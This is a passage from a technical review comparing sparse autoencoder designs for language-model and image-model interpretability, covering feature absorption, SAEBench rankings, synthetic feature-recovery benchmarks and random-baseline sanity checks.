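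Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of portion sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used portion sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents in their main experiment. They also added a standard term to discourage latents that never fire.

Since the first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, training tends to use them for general features that help on many tokens. The nesting also penalizes absorption. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest portion, "dog" is outside it, and both features have a strength of 1. On a dog, the smallest portion's squared error is 1 if "animal" fires, because only the "dog" direction is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both directions are missing. So a Matryoshka SAE, unlike an ordinary one, can't stop "animal" from firing on dogs without increasing its error.

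In a toy model where features formed a tree, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with little overlap. In an ordinary SAE, the general latents did not fire when specific ones did. Bussmann's team then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares their Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
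| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |

The BatchTopK SAE would rank higher on FVE alone, although its measured absorption is almost ten times as high. The Matryoshka SAE's FVE is two points lower, so its reconstruction error is about 7% larger. At higher values of L0, however, Gemma predicted text similarly well from the two designs' reconstructions. Their automated interpretability scores were also similar, as one would expect, because missed cases hardly affect that measure. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

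The absorption and splitting figures were measured only on first letters, in one layer of one model. They might differ for concepts with a deeper hierarchy or less clear boundaries. The design also did well on measures that don't involve spelling, including most of SAEBench's tests of whether latents detect concepts and keep them separate.

### The cost of small inner dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues object in *Feature Hedging* that the inner portions of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, which mix features. The smallest portion in Bussmann's experiment has 2,048 latents, which is in the range of widths where Chanin's team measured the most mixing.

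In the animal example, the smallest portion has no "dog" latent, so it can't tell dogs from other animals. If its "animal" latent has the same value on every animal, its squared error is lowest when the latent's direction includes 0.25 of "dog", because a quarter of animals are dogs. This reduces the error from 0.25 to about 0.19 per animal token. The full dictionary has a "dog" latent, so its reconstruction is best with no "dog" in the "animal" direction. If the loss gives both reconstructions equal weight, the best compromise is about 0.14. The "animal" latent then fires on every animal, but adds a little "dog" each time.

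Mixing makes a general latent's encoder respond more strongly when the specific feature is present, and absorption makes it respond less strongly. Chanin's team therefore proposed giving each inner reconstruction an adjustable weight so that the two effects might cancel out. A weight of zero gives an ordinary SAE, and a weight of one gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. Much higher weights led to mixing, and much lower ones led to absorption.

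The researchers also tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five nested portions, training ten SAEs from different random seeds for each setting. The best results came when each portion had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which gave the smallest portion a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and absorption remained low. SCR should measure roughly what TPP does, but its scores were better with larger weights, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Since Chanin's later audit found both SCR and TPP unreliable, the results for sparse probing and splitting are better evidence. They fit the objection that standard Matryoshka training puts too much weight on the small portions. But no single weight can balance the two effects for every latent, and the researchers suggest that future designs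 could learn a separate weight for each.

Nesting encourages an SAE to learn general latents but doesn't determine which ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that useful latents may not reappear when researchers repeat the training or change L0.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents to keep firing, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a parent and allows it to fire only when the parent fires. If "dog" is a child of "animal", the SAE can't silence "animal" on dogs without silencing "dog" too. This rule protects only the pairs in the tree, so a "dog" latent assigned to another parent could still absorb "animal".

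Two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one example, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Cao and colleagues therefore also want both latents' directions to point toward the more specific concept. To encourage this, they train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from the top level of the tree alone, then from the top two levels, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, they periodically move children that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

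They compared designs on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than both other designs, so protecting general latents doesn't always lower FVE. The main drawback was that many latents never fired, which the researchers attribute to the rigid tree. Some pairs in the tree also failed the test for a shared direction.

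The comparison included the Matching Pursuit SAE, a 2025 design that selects latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. It had the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents scored lower on automated interpretability. Its absorption was the worst of the designs compared, while Tree SAE, which ranked second on reconstruction, had some of the least.

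## What comparisons of SAE designs on language and image models found

In 2024, researchers argued for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs by plotting fidelity against L0, and then checked in other ways that the latents had not become harder to understand. The comparisons that established these designs did not include absorption.

### Ratings of Gated and JumpReLU latents

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the Gated SAE paper, compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. With typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to reach the same fidelity. In a small double-blind study, expert raters found latents from the two designs similarly interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether either design was more interpretable.

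If latents from both designs are equally clear, a person needs to read only half as many to account for an activation equally well. That is a gain in interpretability that ratings of single latents don't measure. But the study was small, so it may have missed a moderate difference in clarity between the designs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At any given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the Gated ones and at least as accurately as the TopK ones. In manual and automated studies of randomly chosen latents, the three designs appeared about equally interpretable.

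The researchers found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, so a random sample of 100 would include one less than 6% of the time. Yet if L0 is 50, 78 such latents would account for about 8 of the 50 active on an average token.

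Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic's interpretability team similarly found in August 2024 that most of the newer designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE.

### Tests of width and L0 on GPT-2

Gao and colleagues used three tests to see whether the latents of TopK SAEs improved along with the reconstruction. They tested SAEs of many widths and L0 values on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries.

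The probe loss uses 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, a separate classifier is trained on every latent, and the lowest loss is kept. This is close to sparse probing with one latent.

To measure explanation quality, they described each latent by short token patterns. They took a text that activates the latent, cut it down to the shortest ending that preserved at least half of the activation, and replaced tokens that made no difference with wildcards. They then measured precision, the share of matches on which the latent fires, and recall, the share of its activations that the patterns match. Both matter because a description can be too broad. In an example they cite from earlier work, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high automated interpretability score.

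The remaining test, ablation sparsity, measures how many of the model's outputs change when they delete a latent. If $v$ lists the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, at the current position and later ones, the effective number of affected outputs is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Gao and colleagues suggest that if a model's computations are sparse, deleting a natural feature should affect few outputs. Their measure of how many outputs a deletion affects equals 100, or 10% of the total, if the deletion changes 100 of 1,000 outputs by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. By this measure, deleting an SAE latent affected 10% to 14% of outputs, compared with 60% for deleting a single entry of the residual stream.

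| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | Probe loss | Token-pattern explanations | Ablation sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More latents, same L0 | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Higher L0, same width | Better | Better, then worse | Worse | Better, then worse |

The decline at high L0 was clear at 512, which is close to the number of entries in the activation. At that L0, latents fire on a large share of tokens and the code is hardly sparse.

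Reconstruction fidelity predicted latent quality well when width changed, but results were mixed when L0 changed. It also predicted fairly well whether TopK or ReLU SAEs had better latents. TopK SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0 and generally had lower probe loss. Token-pattern explanations of their latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

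Gao and colleagues also combined fidelity and interpretability in one measurement. They replaced each latent's value with the value predicted from its token patterns, decoded the result, inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 and recorded the loss. SAEs with more latents and a lower L0 had the lowest loss. A lower L0 makes the ordinary reconstruction worse, but it let the token patterns explain more of the activation. However, token patterns can express only very simple regularities, and richer descriptions might favour a different L0.

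### How SAEBench compared seven designs

These early studies used different models, training data and tests, so their results are hard to combine. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., ICML 2025) applies one set of tests to over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal. P-anneal SAEs start training with an L1 penalty, which is gradually changed to behave more like a count of active latents.

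Each SAE has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. Designs that can't set L0 directly somewhat missed these targets, and the results extend to an L0 of about 1,000. The researchers trained every SAE on 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from the middle of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

Seven designs, three widths, six L0 values and two models make 252 combinations, so most combinations probably have only one SAE. Chanin later found that an SAE's random starting point can affect its sparse probing score more than a small change in design does, so a small difference between designs at one setting is weak evidence. A lead at several consecutive L0 values is more convincing.

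Besides loss recovered and the measures of latent quality described earlier, SAEBench has an unlearning test. It uses latents to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and checks that the model can still answer questions on other subjects. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the available test sets for it to be used in the unlearning test.

### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

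The designs ranked most clearly on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, where BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five performed about equally well, while P-anneal and ReLU still did worse.

The table shows which designs stood out on each measure, for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The entries for Matryoshka SAEs apply to L0 values between about 40 and 200.

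| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Matryoshka, or close to it | No clear loser |
| Automated interpretability | No clear winner | No clear loser |
| Unlearning | No clear winner | No clear loser |

ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstruction, the most feature absorption and the lowest RAVEL scores, so a researcher choosing between a ReLU SAE and a newer design would usually make the same choice whether they judged by variance explained or by interpretability.

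Matryoshka SAEs ranked lower on reconstruction than on interpretability. They came fifth of seven designs on loss recovered at low L0 but had the least absorption and the best RAVEL scores. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs outperformed other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. The likely reason for this pattern is the nested dictionary, which loses some fidelity but keeps general latents intact. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs.

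The ranking of P-anneal and Gated SAEs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss, but P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption. Neither design has a nested dictionary, so nesting can't explain this reversal.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker for ReLU SAEs. With 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they had the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent. But scores on this test fall within a narrow range, and Chanin's repeated runs suggest that two SAEs' scores must differ by about 0.035 before a single run on each is enough to tell them apart, so the result may be partly noise.

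In their summary of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues write that the remaining designs (TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs) are often difficult to tell apart on its measures. Researchers developed these SAEs mainly to improve reconstruction, and at low L0 the designs differ clearly in how much loss they recover. Either better reconstruction barely improved the latents, or the tests are too noisy to detect the improvement. Automated interpretability scores clearly separate SAE latents from neurons and principal components, but they hardly separate one SAE design from another.

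One conflict between the criteria disappeared when the researchers improved their training method. In SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a warning that, by optimising fidelity at a given sparsity, the field had adopted designs with much worse absorption. When they retrained the ReLU SAEs with an improved recipe, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result arose because many latents in the old ReLU SAEs never fired. This is plausible because an SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower, and narrower dictionaries absorb less. Other differences between designs could have similar causes, which is why SAEBench keeps the training data and most other settings the same.

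### The effect of width

Wider dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but increased absorption. Absorption increased only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and their SCR scores generally rose with width, while those of most other designs fell.

A narrow SAE might have an unfair advantage on SCR, because deleting 20 latents removes a larger share of a small dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by deleting different numbers of latents, from 5 to 500, and designs without nesting still tended to do worse when wider. ReLU SAEs were an exception, with SCR scores that rose as width increased from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, although from the lowest level of any design. The researchers suspect that feature splitting and absorption cause the general decline.

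Training length is another possible explanation. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 80, an average latent fired about 10 million times in the narrowest SAEs and about 600,000 times in the widest, so the widest may have been further from their best performance. Training length probably doesn't explain the rise in absorption, though, because absorption tends to increase with training.

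The Gemma Scope SAEs show the same pattern at larger sizes. Across three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and widths from 16,000 to a million latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP worsened. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, but results were mixed in a later one.

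The clearest agreement between the criteria in SAEBench is that fidelity and automated interpretability rise together, and Gao's team found much the same on GPT-2. But this agreement concerns only how easy individual latents are to describe, not whether general concepts keep their own latents.

### The best L0 depends on the measure

A higher L0 improved scores on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP, while a lower L0 often improved automated interpretability scores. Sparse probing and SCR scores tended to be best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every metric, but recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

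The researchers were surprised that RAVEL and TPP scores were best at L0 values above 400, far beyond the usual range. They hypothesise that a very sparse code forces several concepts into each active latent, which fits the experiments on feature mixing. A simpler explanation for the RAVEL result is that the test partly measures fidelity, so a higher L0 may improve the score just by making the reconstruction more accurate.

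The seven designs could all be separated by fidelity only when L0 was below 100, and Matryoshka SAEs led mostly when it was below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the best L0 for this layer of Gemma-2-2B is about 200 to 250. If they are right, the designs differ most where all of them have too few active latents, and choosing a better L0 might matter more than choosing a better design.

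### What remains without SCR and TPP

Chanin's audit casts doubt on SCR and TPP, on which several of these conclusions partly depend. Without those two metrics, ReLU SAEs are still the weakest on loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL, and wider dictionaries still have more absorption. Absorption and RAVEL also still support the case for a higher L0.

Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption and RAVEL, and are at or near the top on sparse probing. The sparse probing result adds little evidence because the scores are so close together. RAVEL is better evidence, since its final score was one of the few measures of latent quality that reliably separated similar SAEs in Chanin's audit. Matryoshka SAEs also came first on RAVEL even though its scores depend on fidelity, which should put them at a disadvantage because they are less faithful. Their lead on absorption is large, but that test covers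 only the first letters of words.

The claim that Matryoshka SAEs get better at separating concepts as they grow is harder to defend, because it relies largely on SCR. The absorption results support only the weaker claim that they get only slightly worse as they grow.

Setting SCR aside also weakens one piece of evidence against Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-160M, fidelity followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. However, sparse probing and absorption also followed different patterns on Pythia, so it remains uncertain how far the rankings carry over to other models.

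### A different algorithm on language and image models

The designs above are all autoencoders trained by gradient descent. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) instead tested an adaptation of KSVD, an older signal-processing algorithm for learning a dictionary. KSVD has no trained encoder and alternates between choosing codes and improving directions.

DB-KSVD chooses a code by picking the direction that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating this on the remainder until it has used the permitted number of latents. It improves a direction by gathering the activations that use it, subtracting the other directions' contributions, and replacing the direction with the one that best accounts for what is left. It updates many directions in parallel and processes the data in batches, which makes the method practical at scale.

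On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 directions and L0 values from 20 to 80, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs on almost every SAEBench measure tested except automated interpretability. It was generally competitive with newer SAE designs, again except on automated interpretability. It needed 2.6 million activations, compared with 500 million for the SAEs.

Valentin's team suspect that the weaker automated interpretability scores come from directions that are too similar. Some were almost identical, and the overlap was greatest at low L0. Adding a nested structure like that of Matryoshka SAEs reduced the overlap and improved automated interpretability and absorption, but made loss recovered and SCR slightly worse. Reduced absorption therefore came with some loss of fidelity under a very different training method too. The SCR result differs from SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs did well on that metric.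 With 16,384 directions, nesting no longer improved automated interpretability significantly.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit for this problem, because they perform similarly despite being so different. But both look for sparse codes that reconstruct activations well, so they could share a limit that comes from this objective. Matryoshka SAEs, which change the objective, had much less absorption than the other SAE designs.

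The researchers also compared DB-KSVD with TopK SAEs on two versions of the image model DINOv2. They used one activation for each of about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and dictionaries of 4,096 directions. To compare the dictionaries alone, they replaced the SAE's encoder with the step-by-step search that DB-KSVD uses.

Their measures differ from those used on language models. Variance explained is the average of separate scores for each entry of the activation, so entries with little variance count as much as those with a lot. The SAE in the earlier example, which reproduces one entry exactly and ignores the other, would score 50% on this measure, compared with 99.0% on the usual FVE. Probing tests how well a single latent can identify each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For automated interpretability, a language model describes the eight images that activate a latent most strongly. CLIP,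 a model that compares images with text, then rates how well each of 100 other images matches the description. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the latent's activations on the same images.

Each cell gives DB-KSVD's score and then that of the TopK SAE. DINOv2-S has activations with 384 entries, and DINOv2-B has 768.

| Model | L0 | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Automated interpretability |
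|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 / 0.749 | 0.833 / 0.907 | 0.796 / 0.781 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 / 0.812 | 0.851 / 0.915 | 0.817 / 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 / 0.866 | 0.861 / 0.924 | 0.803 / 0.694 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 / 0.747 | 0.846 / 0.924 | 0.804 / 0.794 |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 / 0.794 | 0.893 / 0.932 | 0.802 / 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 / 0.833 | 0.926 / 0.942 | 0.803 / 0.778 |

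In all six comparisons, DB-KSVD explained more variance but the SAE was better at probing. On DINOv2-S at an L0 of 16, probing with the best single latent gave an average error rate of 9.3% for the SAE and 16.7% for DB-KSVD. With five latents per class, the error rates were much closer, at 3.9% and 5.2%. DB-KSVD's code apparently contains most of the same information about the classes but spreads it over more latents. Choosing between the two dictionaries by variance explained would therefore select the one whose individual latents match the labelled concepts less well.

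Automated interpretability favours the same dictionary as variance explained, but the agreement is weak evidence. The researchers scored only the 100 latents with the most variance, about 2% of each dictionary. DB-KSVD's scores barely change across L0 values, and the researchers found very similar groups of images and descriptions at each one. The test may mostly reflect a few dominant visual patterns.

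The comparison of variance explained is not entirely even either. DB-KSVD can use a direction with a negative value, and about half of its values were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAE. A direction used with both positive and negative values can replace two latents, which may explain some of DB-KSVD's advantage.

Changing L0 within the SAE avoids this problem. On DINOv2-S, raising L0 from 16 to 64 increased variance explained from 0.749 to 0.866 and probing accuracy from 0.907 to 0.924, but lowered the automated interpretability score from 0.781 to 0.694. On DINOv2-B, variance explained and probing accuracy also increased, while the automated interpretability score changed little.

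## Tests with known features and with random components

Comparisons between SAE designs on real models can't show whether the best-scoring design's latents match the model's features, so researchers have also tested SAEs in settings they control. Some generate activations from features they chose and count how many an SAE recovers. Others randomize part of the SAE or of the studied model, so that there is less to learn, and check whether the scores drop.

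### How many planted features SAEs recover

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction. Each activation contained 20 features on average, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present in each activation. For each feature, the researchers measured its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction.

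In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, not far below the 70% to 72% that Bussmann's SAEs explained on Gemma at an L0 of 40. But these three types of SAE recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

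In the other version, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

The low recovery here is partly due to the feature frequencies the researchers chose. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Because the features occur independently and with similar strengths, each group's share of the variance is roughly the same as its share of occurrences. An SAE that found only the common features would lose little FVE by representing the others badly, just as missing a rare feature hardly lowers FVE on a language model. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against FVE, because no feature in it matters more than another.

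Korznikov's team attribute TopK's success to its fixed number of latents per input, which limits the other solutions that training can settle on. Whatever the cause, TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed at a task that was possible.

The test may still have been unusually difficult. If every feature has a strength of 1 and 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, interference adds noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, to the projection of an activation onto any other feature's direction. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have a projection above 1 and look fully present by chance, twice the number actually present. The researchers argue that real networks would be harder still because their features are also correlated. Correlation could plausibly add difficulty,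 but a real model with thousands of dimensions could have far less interference.

### Recovery and reconstruction on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are present at once. By the same calculation, the noise from interference is only about 0.21 of a feature's strength, so almost no absent feature would look fully present.

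The difficulty comes from how the features relate to each other. The 128 trees contain 10,880 of the 16,384 features. A feature in a tree can occur only when its parent does, and never together with its siblings, so "dog" would require "animal" and exclude "bird". Its strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Weak random correlations also link features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs are presumably too narrow as well.

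To measure recovery, the benchmark pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. It also treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and computes its F1 score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. For most designs, the results hardly varied between seeds, unlike many SAEBench scores. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matches and F1 scores, although they explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of latent quality. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between on all three measures. A researcher choosing by FVE would therefore have picked the design with some of the worst latents.

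This pattern persisted when the researchers varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy. But at the lowest L0, the Matryoshka SAEs did worse because many of their latents almost never fired. When feature strengths varied widely, the old L1 design had the closest matches to the true directions.

The best SAEs detected features with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information for nearly perfect detection, but the SAEs failed to extract some of it.

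### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without the true features

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and selects its latents one at a time, as DB-KSVD does. Each selection depends on the earlier ones, so this procedure can find combinations of latents that a single encoding step would miss.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to test whether Matching Pursuit was using this freedom to find features. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions. More overlap lowered the variance explained for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it raised the variance explained but made the latents match the true features less well. The researchers conclude that Matching Pursuit reduces its error by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

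A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If what remains of the activation after a few steps is pure noise, the best of 4,096 random directions would still remove about 1.7% of its squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 5% in 256. Each step therefore removes more when the same number of latents share fewer dimensions, whether or not the chosen latent represents anything in the activation. Matching Pursuit SAEs also had the best reconstruction and the worst absorption among the designs Cao's team compared on GPT-2, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to artificial data.

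### Conflicting rankings on the same benchmark

Korznikov's team also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and obtained a very different ranking. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each direction and its closest match, without requiring one-to-one pairs.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Match, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | Match, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
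| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs come last here, although they came first in the benchmark's own results. Differences in how matches were scored and how the SAEs were trained may explain part of this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their Matryoshka SAEs with an extra loss term, computed separately for each nested portion, to revive latents that had stopped firing. They found that this improved the SAEs, especially at low L0. Korznikov's team used the hyperparameters from their own synthetic experiment. Neither set of results is enough to conclude that one design generally finds more true features.

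Korznikov and colleagues present the table as further evidence that FVE is misleading, but it supports only part of that claim. The level of FVE is certainly misleading, since BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance at an L0 of 100 with an average match below 0.5. However, FVE is not misleading about how the designs rank. At an L0 of 20, their order is the same on FVE and on match, and at 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied, change places. Every design also improved on both measures when L0 rose from 20 to 100. The benchmark's true L0 is 34, so this agrees with the toy experiments in which having too few active latents was worse than having too many.

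FVE therefore ranked these four designs well but ranked the five in the benchmark's own experiments badly. Unlike the four, the five included Matching Pursuit, which reconstructs with a more powerful search than the others, and a Matryoshka SAE trained well enough to benefit from its nesting. FVE seems most likely to rank designs badly when they differ in their training objectives or in how they search for a code.

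### Known properties of a trained model

In an earlier study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) wanted known answers to test against while still using trained networks. They trained SAEs on language models that had learned from written records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the position on the board, so a program can label each activation with properties such as "there is a knight on F3". They measured how well the latents captured these properties. They also used this setting to introduce the training method behind P-anneal SAEs, which improved both the usual measures and the new board-based ones.

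The activations here come from real training, so researchers don't have to guess how features are distributed or how they overlap. But people still choose which properties to look for. A model that predicts moves might represent the position in other terms, such as which pieces are under attack. If no latent corresponds to the knight on F3, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the model may never have had one in that form. Planted features remove this doubt, but they are artificial.

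### Whether real features resemble planted ones

Both synthetic tests assume that features are single directions in superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a best case. An SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, so they conclude that the SAE designs and their training are at fault, not only the assumptions. They are more cautious about interpreting success, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and real models may have properties that no one has thought to simulate.

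In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged the evidence that led many people to accept superposition. His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1. According to the Hindustan Times, he now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, because it also fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron with one meaning develops related ones. In his essay, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think that the network had packed unrelated things together.

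He supports this with two audits. In a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range) had one main function, often with minor related ones.

In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 1.7% included only the 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4's short explanation captured more than half of the variance. A neuron with one main meaning and several offshoots could easily fail that test.

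Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Cammarata describes his view as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

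Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the network. Most of the SAEs in these comparisons are applied to the residual stream, not to neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and each layer adds the output of 6,400 neurons to it. If most of those neurons represent separate concepts, the stream must carry them in superposition.

The idea of offshoots is a more direct challenge to the synthetic tests, whose features have random directions and are either present or absent. If real concepts have no sharp boundaries between them and related ones share directions, it may not be possible to count how many an SAE has recovered.

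### Training SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov's team tested whether the usual scores require an SAE to learn its directions and firing patterns at all. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every direction stays at its random starting point, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate a latent. Training can change only its threshold and its decoder direction.
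- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Their main results are for SAEs with 73,728 latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They report that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.79 against the trained SAEs' 0.85 for variance explained, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL.

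The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other three from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieves all four. The table gives average scores over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
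| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder explains 57% of the variance, or 58% in the JumpReLU version, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. It therefore leaves nearly three times as much variance unexplained. The researchers drew the random directions to have the same covariance as real activations, which gave the frozen decoder some information about the data and raised its score. When they drew the directions uniformly, the BatchTopK version explained 43%.

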